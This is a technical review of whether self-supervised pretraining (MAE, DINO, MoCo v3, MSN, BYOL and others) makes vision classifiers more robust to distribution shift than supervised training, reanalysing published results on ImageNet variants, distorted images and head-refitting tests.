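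## Which objective gives the most robust classifier when all use only ImageNet-1k?

Which objective is most robust depends on the size of the network. At ViT-B, the smallest of the three sizes compared here, no objective is clearly the most robust. Much of the advantage that some papers report for pretraining without labels comes from comparing it with a weak supervised baseline. At ViT-H, MAE does far better than supervised training on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

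In each experiment, researchers pretrain a vision transformer on the ImageNet-1k images without labels, fully fine-tune it on the labels of the same images, and test it on the four sets without further changes. The supervised network skips pretraining and learns the labels from random starting weights, since pretraining and fine-tuning on the same labels would repeat the same task. All the networks learn from the same labels, so the comparison shows what pretraining without labels adds.

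### MAE and supervised training at three sizes

In their masked autoencoder paper, He et al. pretrained ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H for 1,600 epochs, then fine-tuned ViT-B for 100 epochs and the two larger networks for 50. For comparison, they trained supervised versions of ViT-B for 300 epochs and of ViT-L and ViT-H for 200. Every column below gives accuracy in per cent, except ImageNet-C, which gives mCE (lower is better).

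| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 82.3 | 45.8 | 27.2 | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| ViT-B, MAE | 83.6 | 51.7 | 35.9 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| ViT-L, supervised | 82.6 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 50.9 | 37.5 |
| ViT-L, MAE | 85.9 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 59.9 | 45.3 |
| ViT-H, supervised | 83.1 | 41.3 | 33.1 | 50.3 | 38.0 |
| ViT-H, MAE | 86.9 | 33.8 | 68.2 | 64.4 | 49.6 |

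At ViT-B, supervised training is clearly better than MAE on corrupted images (ImageNet-C) and slightly better on renditions (ImageNet-R) and sketches (ImageNet-Sketch). MAE is better only on ImageNet-A. At ViT-L, MAE is better on all four sets, though by only half a point on ImageNet-C. At ViT-H, MAE leads by a large margin on all four. For example, the ViT-H trained with MAE correctly classifies about 19,300 of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R, compared with about 15,100 for the supervised one.

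The ranking reverses because MAE improves with model size and supervised training hardly does. From ViT-B to ViT-H, MAE gains 16.1 points on ImageNet-R, while supervised training gains 0.9. Supervised training also gains less than a point of ordinary accuracy.

He and colleagues had trouble training the larger supervised networks, ViT-L and ViT-H, because the loss often became NaN (not a number) with existing recipes. Their own recipe fixed this, but both networks still tended to overfit unless the researchers averaged the weights over the course of training. Without averaging, accuracy fell as the networks grew, from 82.1% for ViT-B to 81.5% for ViT-L and 80.9% for ViT-H.

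MAE's lead at ViT-H partly reflects how poorly a network of 632 million parameters learns from only 1.28 million labelled images under supervised training. In ordinary accuracy, MAE's gains with size resemble those of supervised pretraining on JFT-300M, a much larger labelled dataset, so labels may be a good enough target for a large network that has more images to learn from. In 2021, He and colleagues described supervised recipes for ViT-L and ViT-H as unexplored, so a better recipe might beat their supervised baselines at these sizes.

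The ranking of MAE and MoCo v3, a version of MoCo for vision transformers, also changes with model size, at least in ordinary accuracy. *Correlational Image Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (2023) lists 81.4% for MoCo v3 and 80.6% for MAE at ViT-S, which is smaller than ViT-B, although MAE was pretrained for only 300 passes. At ViT-L, He and colleagues list 84.1% for MoCo v3 and 85.9% for MAE. The robustness results below for MoCo v3 and DINO cover only ViT-B, so the evidence at ViT-H is limited to MAE and supervised training.

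### DINO, MoCo v3 and MSN at ViT-B

In *MultiMAE*, Bachmann, Mizrahi and colleagues (2022) tested four ViT-B networks on the same test sets. They used the official weights for DINO, MoCo v3 and DeiT, a supervised vision transformer, and pretrained MAE themselves for 1,600 passes over the training data. Fine-tuning took 100 passes.

| ViT-B network | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
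|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (DeiT) | 81.8 | 49.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 | 31.4 |
| DINO | 83.1 | 45.5 | 35.5 | 48.1 | 35.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 82.8 | 46.2 | 33.2 | 48.4 | 35.6 |
| MAE | 83.3 | 51.6 | 35.1 | 49.3 | 35.5 |

In this table, supervised training comes last on everything except ImageNet-C, where MAE is worse. DINO, MoCo v3 and MAE each beat it by at least four points on renditions and sketches. A reader who saw only these numbers would conclude that pretraining without labels makes a classifier considerably more robust. (Bachmann and colleagues' own method, MultiMAE, does better still on renditions and sketches, but its training uses maps from a network that learned from other labelled images, so it falls outside a comparison limited to ImageNet-1k.)

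The networks pretrained without labels differ from each other mainly on corrupted images. MAE's mCE is 5.4 points worse than MoCo v3's and 6.1 worse than DINO's. This fits their pretraining recipes, since DINO's includes blur and colour changes, while MAE's uses only crops and flips. On renditions, MAE is about a point ahead after fine-tuning, although colour distortion should give frozen DINO and MoCo features an advantage there. On sketches, all three are within 0.2 points of each other. Fine-tuning may have removed any difference in the pretrained features.

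He et al. (in TensorFlow) and Bachmann et al. (in PyTorch) each trained a ViT-B with MAE, using nearly the same settings. Their results differ by 0.1 points on ImageNet-C, 0.8 on ImageNet-A, and 1.0 on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so a gap of about one point between two single runs doesn't show which objective is more robust. The supervised ViT-B's 1.1-point leads over MAE on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are therefore too small to favor supervised training, but its 5.9-point lead on ImageNet-C is well beyond this variation between runs.

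Fine-tuning adds more variation. In He and colleagues' table, ViT-B reaches 82.8% on ImageNet with DINO and 83.2% with MoCo v3. In Bachmann and colleagues' table, it reaches 83.1% with DINO and 82.8% with MoCo v3. The order reverses between the papers, so neither method is reliably more accurate at this size.

A fifth objective, MSN, gives a similar result on corruptions. *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (Assran, Caron and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a form of self-distillation in which the student receives a view with some patches hidden. Like SwAV, MSN uses a list of prototypes, and the student has to match its incomplete view to the same prototypes that the teacher matches to a complete view of the same image. MSN doesn't predict pixels, and it alters the views in the same ways as SimCLR.

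After fine-tuning, MSN's ViT-B has an mCE of 46.6 on ImageNet-C and scores 37.5% on ImageNet-A, 50.0% on ImageNet-R and 36.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. It beats He and colleagues' MAE on all four sets, although its ordinary ImageNet accuracy is slightly lower (83.4% against 83.6%). Its leads on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are under two points, and the fine-tuning settings differ. Assran and colleagues, for example, skipped layers at random twice as often. The 5.1-point difference in mCE is harder to dismiss because DINO and MoCo v3 have nearly the same lead over MAE.

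MSN's mCE is 30 points lower than that of the only supervised network in its comparison, a ResNet-50 at 76.7. However, He and colleagues' supervised ViT-B has an mCE of 45.8, slightly better than MSN's, so the architecture and training recipe can account for the whole gap without any contribution from the objective.

### How much of the gap comes from the supervised recipe?

DeiT and the supervised ViT-B from He et al. have the same architecture and learned from the same images and labels, but they were trained differently. Their standard accuracy differs by only half a point, but He et al.'s model is better by 3.9 points of mCE, 3.0 points on ImageNet-A, 5.9 on ImageNet-R and 4.2 on ImageNet-Sketch.

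Differences in test procedure between the two papers are unlikely to explain this, since their MAE results agree to within a point. It is therefore reasonable to compare Bachmann and colleagues' results for DINO, MoCo v3 and MAE with the stronger supervised network as well. The next table shows each objective's lead over each baseline, with negative numbers where the supervised network is better.

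| Objective and baseline | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO over DeiT | 4.2 | 11.3 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| DINO over the stronger baseline | 0.3 | 8.3 | −1.3 | −0.2 |
| MoCo v3 over DeiT | 3.5 | 9.0 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| MoCo v3 over the stronger baseline | −0.4 | 6.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| MAE over DeiT | −1.9 | 10.9 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| MAE over the stronger baseline | −5.8 | 7.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

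A stronger supervised recipe eliminates the advantage of all three objectives on renditions and sketches. On corrupted images, it removes 93% of DINO's advantage and all of MoCo v3's. On ImageNet-A, the three objectives keep most of their lead, which shrinks by a quarter to a third. With the stronger recipe, supervised training has an mCE between 45.5 and 46.6, as do DINO, MoCo v3 and MSN, and only MAE falls outside that range.

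Other papers have used similarly weak baselines. The supervised ViT-B in *Correlational Image Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* has the same ordinary accuracy as DeiT (81.8%), an mCE of 48.5 and an ImageNet-R accuracy of 44.7%. *SupMAE* (2022), which adds class labels to masked pretraining, also uses DeiT as the supervised baseline. It summarises robustness as the average of the three accuracies and 100 minus the mCE. MAE averages 41.8 and DeiT 39.4, an apparent benefit of 2.4 points from masked pretraining. He and colleagues' supervised ViT-B would average 41.6, which would reduce MAE's lead to 0.2.

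A similar problem affects ordinary accuracy with ResNet-50. *Corrupted Image Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (2022) found that some networks pretrained without labels did worse than one trained from scratch when the fine-tuning recipe was more demanding. *Correlational Image Modeling* shows the same pattern. After 300 epochs of supervised training, a ResNet-50 without pretraining reaches 79.8%, compared with 79.6% for MoCo v2 and 79.5% for SimMIM, a masked method related to MAE. SwAV does best of the established methods, at 80.1%.

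In a shorter comparison with 100 passes, SimMIM didn't make the ResNet-50 more robust either. The SimMIM network has the same mCE as the one trained from scratch (77.0) and scores about one point lower on each of the other three sets. This comparison covers only one masked method and one convolutional network, but it doesn't suggest that masked objectives improve robustness on every architecture.

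### What differs between the supervised recipes?

He and colleagues designed their supervised recipe to keep training stable. It uses large batches of 4,096 images, strong weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero), and a warm-up of 20 passes through the training data, during which the learning rate rises gradually. It also averages the weights over training, giving recent weights the most influence.

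Averaging raised ViT-B's ordinary accuracy from 82.1% to 82.3%, which accounts for 0.2 points of the half-point difference from DeiT. Its effect on robustness was not measured separately, because the robustness results are only for the complete recipe. Finding the source of the 5.9-point difference on renditions would require removing one ingredient at a time and testing each resulting network on ImageNet-R.

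The supervised recipe also uses strong augmentation. RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations to each image, mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. He and colleagues used all three at the same strengths when fine-tuning MAE, so these augmentations alone can't explain why the supervised ViT-B handles corruptions better than MAE.

How long each network trained on altered images could help explain these results. The supervised ViT-B trained on strongly altered images for 300 passes, while MAE's ViT-B had 1,600 passes on lightly altered images and only 100 on strongly altered ones. DINO, MoCo v3 and MSN also had a short fine-tuning, but their pretraining already included many alterations, so they too trained on altered images for a long time. This would explain why the supervised network and these three view-matching methods resist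 corruptions about equally well.

The larger networks fit this explanation less well. At ViT-L, supervised training had 200 passes with strong augmentation and MAE had only 50, yet MAE's mCE was slightly better. Either the larger size compensates for the shorter exposure, or something else causes MAE's weakness at ViT-B. Fine-tuning an MAE ViT-B for 300 passes would test the explanation directly, provided the longer fine-tuning didn't cause overfitting.

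Equal numbers of passes don't mean equal amounts of training, because MAE's encoder processes a quarter of each image per pass, while contrastive methods process two or more full views. On the same hardware, 1,600 passes of MAE with a ViT-L took 31 hours and 300 passes of MoCo v3 took 36 hours. The supervised networks had no pretraining stage, so MAE's advantage at larger model sizes also comes with many more passes over the images.

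### Do MAE's gains exceed what higher accuracy predicts?

MAE's ordinary accuracy is 3.3 points higher than supervised training's at ViT-L and 3.8 points higher at ViT-H. Networks with higher ordinary accuracy usually do better under shift too, so this difference explains part of MAE's lead on the four test sets.

Effective robustness measures whether masked pretraining improves robustness beyond what its higher accuracy predicts, but the papers include no supervised vision transformers of matching accuracy for comparison. Their supervised ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H have accuracies between 81.8% and 83.1%, while MAE's ViT-L reaches 85.9%. The estimates below are rough because they extrapolate well beyond the supervised results.

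Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-A rises by at least eight points for each point gained on ImageNet. As a guide, multiplying a network's lead in ImageNet accuracy by eight gives the ImageNet-A lead that ImageNet accuracy alone would predict. Each lead in the table is over He and colleagues' supervised network of the same size.

| Network | Lead on ImageNet | Predicted lead on ImageNet-A | Actual lead on ImageNet-A |
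|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 0.8 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| MSN, ViT-B | 1.1 | 8.8 | 10.3 |
| MAE, ViT-B | 1.3 | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| MAE, ViT-L | 3.3 | 26.4 | 27.5 |
| MAE, ViT-H | 3.8 | 30.4 | 35.1 |

Ordinary accuracy predicts most of the lead in every row. At ViT-H, higher accuracy alone would be expected to produce about 30 of the 35 points that He et al. cite as their example of how much worse supervised training performs. Since eight is a minimum, the true prediction may be higher. The small remainder could also arise because Hendrycks et al. built ImageNet-A from images that supervised networks get wrong.

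Results for MAE at different lengths of pretraining suggest that roughly the same slope holds for vision transformers. *AEMIM* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares MAE's ViT-B after 300, 800 and 1,600 passes. Between 300 and 1,600 passes, accuracy rose from 82.9% to 83.6% on ImageNet and from 30.9% to 35.9% on ImageNet-A, a gain of about seven points on ImageNet-A for each point on ImageNet. The other scores barely changed: mCE improved from 52.4 to 51.7, ImageNet-R from 48.1% to 48.3% and ImageNet-Sketch from 34.2% to 34.5%.

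Longer pretraining accounts for more than half of MAE's lead on ImageNet-A at ViT-B. MAE leads He and colleagues' supervised network by 3.7 points after 300 passes and by 8.7 after 1,600. On renditions and sketches, MAE's ViT-B at best matches the supervised network after 1,600 passes, and the trend gives no reason to expect that more passes would make it better than the supervised network.

*Correlational Image Modeling* provides a rough estimate of how accuracy on renditions and sketches rises with ImageNet accuracy. Its supervised ResNet-50 scores 78.1% on ImageNet and 36.0% on ImageNet-R, and its supervised ViT-B scores 81.8% and 44.7%. That is a gain of about 2.4 points on ImageNet-R for each point on ImageNet, and the same calculation for ImageNet-Sketch gives 1.9. At these rates, MAE's ViT-L would lead by 7.8 points on renditions and 6.2 on sketches, close to its actual leads of 9.0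 and 7.8.

At ViT-H, MAE leads supervised training by 14.1 points on renditions and 11.6 on sketches, while the slopes predict leads of 8.9 and 7.2. The unexplained difference, roughly five points on renditions and four on sketches, is the best evidence in these papers that masked pretraining adds robustness beyond ordinary accuracy, but it is weak. The slopes come from comparing a convolutional network with a transformer, and the two supervised ViT-B recipes differ by 5.9 and 4.2 points on these sets despite almost equal ordinary accuracy. A better supervised recipe for ViT-H might therefore close the remaining gap.

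MAE's larger networks do no better on corrupted images than expected from their accuracy on clean images. Compared with supervised training, MAE makes 19% fewer errors on clean images at ViT-L, but its mCE is only 1% lower. At ViT-H, the reductions are 22% and 18%. Errors on clean and corrupted images needn't fall in proportion, but a network unusually resistant to corruption should show a larger reduction on corrupted images than on clean ones.

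Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a lower mean corruption error (mCE). When He and colleagues fine-tuned MAE's ViT-H on images of 448 × 448 pixels instead of 224 × 224, its ImageNet-1k accuracy rose from 86.9% to 87.8%. Accuracy also rose on ImageNet-A (to 76.7%), ImageNet-R (to 66.5%) and ImageNet-Sketch (to 50.9%), but mCE worsened from 33.8 to 36.8.

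## How robust are the pretrained features before fine-tuning?

The comparisons so far used fully fine-tuned classifiers, whose robustness may not come from pretraining. Tests of frozen features measure the effect of pretraining more directly. On distorted images, networks trained to match views of an image keep slightly more information about the classes than supervised networks do, though the advantage is smaller than the published percentages suggest. Frozen MAE features do poorly. The ranking of the methods also depends on how experimenters read the features.

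### Nearest neighbours on distorted images

In *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*, Zhong and colleagues (2022) compared eleven ResNet-50s that other groups had pretrained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Two had learned from labels and nine by matching views of the same image. The paper calls all nine "contrastive", but "view-matching" is more accurate because several use no negatives. BYOL, for example, trains a student network to predict the features of a slowly updated teacher, and Barlow Twins makes the features of two views agree while keeping the individual features uncorrelated with one another.

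A nearest-neighbour classifier used the frozen networks' features to classify images from five datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes), STL-10 (larger photographs in 10 classes), a set covering 196 car models and a set covering 70 aircraft types. It used 50 neighbours on the first three datasets and five on the other two.

Each dataset went through six distortions. Two were gamma distortions, which turn a pixel value *x* between 0 and 255 into 255 × (*x*/255)^γ, rounded to a whole number. With γ = 0.2, a dark value of 64 becomes 193, and with γ = 5 it becomes 0. The other four were global and local shuffling, each with a small and a large patch size. Global shuffling cuts the image into square patches and rearranges them, which destroys the overall layout but keeps the detail inside each patch. Local shuffling leaves the patches in place and rearranges the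 pixels within each one.

Many of the shuffled images are unrecognisable to people. Zhong and colleagues wanted to know which information the networks rely on, and chose distortions that ordinary augmentation doesn't include. Shuffling was therefore new to all the networks. Gamma distortion was less new to the view-matching networks, because the colour changes in their training also alter brightness and contrast.

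Averaged over the five datasets, the supervised networks lost 39.8% and 40.7% of their accuracy, and the view-matching networks lost between 32.8% and 36.5%.

Zhong and colleagues applied the same rearrangement or value of γ to every image in a dataset, which suggests that they distorted the stored images as well as the test images. If so, their experiment measures whether the classes stay separable when all the images are distorted alike, whereas ImageNet-C tests a classifier that was fitted on clean images and then receives distorted ones.

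### Why the relative drops are misleading

The percentages are relative drops, and the networks started from very different accuracies. The table below shows raw accuracies averaged over the five datasets. Its last column gives the published relative drop, which is the average of the drops calculated separately for each dataset.

| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Distorted accuracy | Relative drop |
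|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, first | 63.0% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Supervised, second | 64.0% | 39.7% | 40.7% |
| BYOL | 62.1% | 41.2% | 35.6% |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 62.0% | 41.2% | 36.0% |
| Barlow Twins | 60.9% | 41.1% | 34.7% |
| SwAV, first | 57.3% | 39.2% | 33.9% |
| SwAV, second | 58.9% | 40.0% | 34.5% |
| SimCLR v2 | 57.9% | 37.7% | 36.5% |
| SimSiam | 57.1% | 38.6% | 34.4% |
| MoCo v2, first | 53.3% | 36.4% | 32.8% |
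| MoCo v2, second | 55.8% | 36.5% | 35.7% |

All nine view-matching networks have a smaller relative drop in accuracy than either supervised network. However, only four of them classify more of the distorted images correctly, and their lead is at most about 1.5 percentage points. The first MoCo network has the smallest drop and the lowest accuracy on distorted images. It does worse than the first supervised network on each of the five datasets. The two MoCo networks are almost equally accurate on distorted images, but their drops differ by three percentage points because the second is more accurate on clean images.

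BYOL and DeepCluster-v2 (a clustering method related to SwAV) allow the fairest comparison, since their clean accuracy is close to that of the supervised networks. On CIFAR-10, BYOL's accuracy falls from 87.5% on clean images to 61.9% on distorted ones, and the first supervised network's falls from 86.4% to 59.2%. On CIFAR-100, BYOL falls from 67.4% to 38.4% and the supervised network from 65.1% to 35.6%. BYOL leads by nearly three points on distorted images, but it already led by one or two points on clean images. The best view-matching networks therefore seem to have only slightly more robust features than the supervised ones.

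The problem is worse for MAE. Zhong and colleagues repeated the test with vision transformers, using a milder gamma distortion (2.5 in place of 5). The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Transformer | Clean accuracy | Distorted accuracy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (original ViT) | 94.2% | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Supervised (DeiT) | 95.4% | 71.5% | 25.0% |
| DINO | 96.7% | 76.5% | 20.9% |
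| MoCo v3 | 96.2% | 74.1% | 22.9% |
| MAE | 77.1% | 61.6% | 20.0% |

MAE has the smallest relative drop and the lowest accuracy in both columns. DINO classifies distorted images about as accurately as MAE classifies clean ones.

Strong shuffling destroys so much information that good and bad features end up with similar accuracies. After local shuffling in 4 × 4 patches, DeiT scores 53.1% and MAE 53.3%, yet DeiT has lost 44% of its accuracy and MAE only 31%, because MAE's clean accuracy was lower. Zhong and colleagues warn that their measure becomes unreliable when clean accuracies differ too much. They tried to compensate by choosing networks with similar accuracy and testing on many datasets, but MAE's clean accuracy is too low for either to help.

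MAE has a weakness to gamma distortion that its low starting accuracy can't explain. With γ = 0.2, MAE loses 6.1 points on CIFAR-10, while DINO loses 3.8 and DeiT 4.7, although both start about 20 points higher. This fits MAE's objective, which requires the network to record brightness, and its training recipe, which doesn't vary brightness. On STL-10, where MAE starts at 90.7%, its average relative drop is 27.2%, narrowly the largest of the five, compared with 20.1% for DINO.

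The two supervised transformers, the original ViT and DeiT, also differ more than DeiT and DINO do. At γ = 0.2, the original ViT loses 24% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10, while DeiT loses 5%. As with fine-tuned classifiers, the choice of supervised baseline can matter more than whether a model is pretrained with labels or view matching.

### Distorted pretraining images

Zhong and colleagues also pretrained small ResNets from scratch on gamma-distorted or shuffled images and tested them on images with the same distortion. In this test, the view-matching networks did worse than the supervised ones. On CIFAR-10, supervised networks lost 16.7% of their accuracy on average, compared with 20.3% for MoCo v2, 21.1% for BYOL, 21.7% for Barlow Twins and 25.2% for DINO.

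The gap was wider on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Across eight shuffling settings, MoCo v2 lost an average of 28.0% of its accuracy, two and a half times the 11.0% average for supervised training. The 11.0% is calculated from the eight supervised drops in the paper's table, because the published average of 6.65% appears to be a mistake. Clean accuracies were similar this time (77.1% for supervised training and 74.4% for MoCo), so the relative drops are reasonably comparable.

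The cause seems to be random cropping. MoCo has to match two crops of an image. If the image is shuffled first, each crop contains a different jumble of fragments, and the crops no longer share the arrangement that the test images have. Supervised training depends much less on cropping. A supervised ResNet-18 trained with no augmentation still reached 87.7% on clean CIFAR-10.

To test this explanation, Zhong and colleagues reversed the order, cropping the clean image first and then shuffling the crop, so every training image had the same fixed arrangement. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where "global" and "local" are the two kinds of shuffling and the numbers are patch sizes in pixels.

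| Training | No shuffling | Global, 4 × 4 | Global, 8 × 8 | Local, 4 × 4 | Local, 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo, shuffle then crop | 82.6% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 59.6% | 70.1% |
| MoCo, crop then shuffle | 82.6% | 77.6% | 73.5% | 78.1% | 81.3% |
| Supervised, crop then shuffle | 92.2% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 83.6% | 90.0% |

Changing the order reduces MoCo's average relative drop from 23% to 6%, slightly less than the 8% for supervised training. Training with MoCo's loss can therefore produce useful features from shuffled images, provided that the augmentations suit the data. Cropping may be a poor choice for pretraining on unusual images, such as scans in which position has a fixed meaning.

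View-matching did better when the distortion changed the composition of the dataset but left individual images intact. One experiment replaced CIFAR-10 with an equally large set of images from a generative network. Accuracy on real test images fell from 87.8% to 80.0% for supervised training, but only from 82.6% to 82.2% for MoCo. Another experiment compared a balanced set of 115,000 ImageNet photographs with an equally large set in which classes had between five and 1,280 images. After pretraining on the unbalanced set, the supervised network's accuracy on the rarest classes fell from 44.9% to 41.0%, while MoCo's stayed near 31%. MoCo's loss ignores labels, so it can't favour the common classes as directly, but MoCo was still about ten points less accurate than the supervised network on the rarest ones.

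### Spreading out supervised features

Why might view-matching features tolerate distortion slightly better? Zhong and colleagues suggest that supervised training packs the images of each class too closely together. They measure this with feature uniformity. Scale every feature list *f*(*x*) to length one, so that each image becomes a point on a sphere. For pairs of images $x_0$ and $x_1$ drawn at random, uniformity is

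$$U(f)=-\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x_0,x_1}\!\left[e^{-2\lVert f(x_0)-f(x_1)\rVert^2}\right]$$

Higher values of *U* mean that the images' features are more spread out. If every image has the same features, all distances are zero and *U* = 0. If the features of any two images are at right angles, the squared distance is always 2 and *U* = 4.

On CIFAR-10, MoCo's uniformity rose above 2.5 during training, while supervised networks ended between about 1.25 and 2.2. The difference was clearer within single classes, where images moved further apart in MoCo's features and closer together in the supervised network's as training went on. Supervised contrastive learning, which uses a loss like MoCo's but treats all images with the same label as positives, also compressed the classes. This suggests that the labels cause the compression, whatever form the loss takes.

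Compressing a class can hurt robustness because the network may have discarded details that would still identify a car after the brightness or layout changes.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by rewarding a supervised network for spreading its features:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}-0.01\,U(f)$$

They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, separately with this loss, the ordinary loss, and a version with the sign reversed to reward packing the features together.

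| Loss | Uniformity | Clean | Gamma 5 | Local shuffle, 4 × 4 | Global shuffle, 4 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1.98 | 94.2% | 72.9% | 37.9% | 39.7% |
| Rewarding spread | 2.69 | 94.2% | 74.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Penalising spread | 1.12 | 94.6% | 71.5% | 36.2% | 37.9% |

Rewarding spread raised accuracy by 1.6 points under gamma distortion and by more than four points under each kind of shuffling, without reducing accuracy on clean images. Penalising spread had the opposite effect. All three networks learned from the same images and labels and had nearly equal clean accuracy, so this is better evidence about the cause than the comparison of downloaded ResNet-50s. But the evidence comes from one small architecture and one small dataset, and the gain is largest on distortions that few cameras produce.

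### Separating the features from the classifier

A frozen network can fail on shifted data for two reasons. Its features may lack the information needed, or they may contain it while the linear classifier on top (the "head") relies on something else. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, separate these by fitting two heads to the same frozen network. The ordinary head learns from the original training distribution. The second head learns from a small set of labelled images from the shifted distribution. Let $A$ be the ordinary head's accuracy on ordinary test data, $B$ its accuracy on shifted test data, and $C$ the second head's accuracy on shifted test data. The total loss of accuracy then splits into two parts:

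$$A-B=(C-B)+(A-C)$$

The first part, $C-B$, is the head bias, and the second, $A-C$, is the shift sensitivity.

A supervised network that detects tumours in slides from several hospitals scores 90.3% at the hospitals it trained on and 79.4% at a new one, a loss of 10.9 points. With the same features, a head fitted on slides from the new hospital reaches 86.8%. The original head therefore accounts for 7.4 of the lost points, and the other 3.5 remain after refitting. Shi and colleagues call the total loss "effective robustness", but it is a plain drop in accuracy, without the baseline curve that Taori and colleagues use in their measure.

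Their networks have no ImageNet pretraining and learn from each task's own training images, through labels, view matching (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) or one of four autoencoders. The autoencoders compress and reconstruct complete images instead of hiding patches as MAE does, so they don't test MAE. All the methods use the same augmentations in each task, which removes a common confounder.

Two of the tasks are artificial. In MNIST-CIFAR, every image joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph, and the head must classify the object in the photograph. During training, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with an aeroplane, so the digit alone gives the answer. The shifted images pair digits and photographs at random. In CdSprites, the head must classify the shape, and colour always matches shape during training but not in the shifted images. The other two tasks are tumour detection (Camelyon17)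 and land use in satellite images (FMoW), both from WILDS.

Each cell in the table gives accuracy on shifted data, first with the ordinary head and then with the head fitted on shifted data. FMoW figures are for the worst region.

| Task | View matching | Autoencoders | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR, object | 51.3% → 86.1% | 50.6% → 79.9% | 50.7% → 51.5% |
| CdSprites, shape | 33.4% → 82.7% | 33.4% → 52.5% | 33.3% → 44.0% |
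| Camelyon17 | 81.0% → 89.8% | 55.2% → 86.9% | 79.4% → 86.8% |
| FMoW | 22.3% → 29.6% | 15.5% → 22.8% | 28.7% → 35.6% |

With ordinary heads, every method scores at chance on both artificial tasks (50% for two objects and 33.3% for three shapes). Refitting the head raises accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR by 35 points for view matching and by less than one point for supervised training. The view-matching network had encoded the photograph, but its ordinary head used the digit, whereas the supervised network had barely encoded the photograph. This difference is expected from the losses, because once the digit gives the label every time, learning to recognise cars does not reduce cross-entropy any further.

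That reward returns as soon as the shortcut sometimes fails. When Shi and colleagues changed CdSprites so that colour predicted shape only some of the time, heads refitted on either supervised or view-matching features classified the shapes perfectly. View matching has a large advantage on this dataset only when the correlation in the training data is perfect. Real shortcuts usually have exceptions. In Waterbirds, for example, 5% of the training birds appear against the "wrong" background.

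Results on the real tasks are mixed. On Camelyon17, view matching scores three points higher than supervised training with refitted heads. Much of this lead comes from SimCLR, which scores 92.7%, while SimSiam scores 86.7%, which differs from supervised training by no more than the variation between runs. On FMoW, supervised training scores six points higher than view matching with either head.

Shi and colleagues nevertheless describe the supervised network as much less robust on FMoW, because its shift sensitivity is 37.7 points, against 9.1 for view matching. As with MAE, most of this gap comes from the difference in accuracy on the ordinary test. The supervised network scores 73.3% there and view matching 38.7%, so a loss of 37.7 points would leave view matching with an accuracy of only 1%. The supervised network is still more accurate in new regions, which makes it the better choice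 for them. An earlier workshop version, *How Robust Are Pre-Trained Models to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2022), concludes that view-matching models are consistently more robust and therefore generalise better. The FMoW accuracies contradict the claim that they generalise better.

Shi and colleagues made the real tasks harder by selecting training images so that the hospital or region predicted the label. With a perfect correlation on Camelyon17, refitted heads reached 80.9% accuracy for view matching, 83.1% for autoencoders and 73.4% for supervised training. On FMoW, view matching moved ahead of supervised training, but only by 26.9% to 25.7%. Supervised features therefore deteriorate most as the shortcut becomes more reliable, as on the artificial tasks. The size of the effect on Camelyon17 is uncertain because supervised accuracy varied by about six points between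 runs, and BYOL was hardly better than supervised training, at 74.8%.

Refitting the head requires labelled images from the new hospital or region, which are normally unavailable under distribution shift. On the two real tasks, these images amount to 10% of the original shifted test set. The refitted result shows that a linear classifier can find the information in the features, but not that a classifier fitted on the original data would use it. On Camelyon17, the autoencoders match supervised training with refitted heads, but with ordinary heads they score 55.2%, close to guessing, while supervised training scores 79.4%. A hospital without labelled slides of its own would therefore get little from the autoencoder.

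Shi and colleagues propose the refitted head as a standard test for features. It is useful for finding out why a classifier failed and for estimating how much a few new labels would help. The ordinary head is still the right test for predicting how a classifier will perform at a new site without new labels.

### Do rankings survive a change of protocol?

Fine-tuning can reverse the ranking of pretrained networks. In Zhong and colleagues' tests of ResNet-50s, nearest-neighbour classification correctly identified 26.8% of clean car photographs with supervised features and 13.8% with the second MoCo network's features. After ten epochs of full fine-tuning, MoCo led 85.7% to 75.1%. On distorted photographs, the supervised network led 13.1% to 8.3% with nearest neighbours, but MoCo led 51.7% to 39.6% after fine-tuning.

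Barlow Twins, by contrast, lost its advantage over the supervised network after fine-tuning. Its average relative drop was smaller than the supervised network's with nearest neighbours (34.7% against 39.8%) but larger after fine-tuning (28.7% against 26.1%). The other view-matching networks had smaller drops than the supervised one both before and after fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Barlow Twins with a different optimiser than the supervised network, so the features may not be the only cause.

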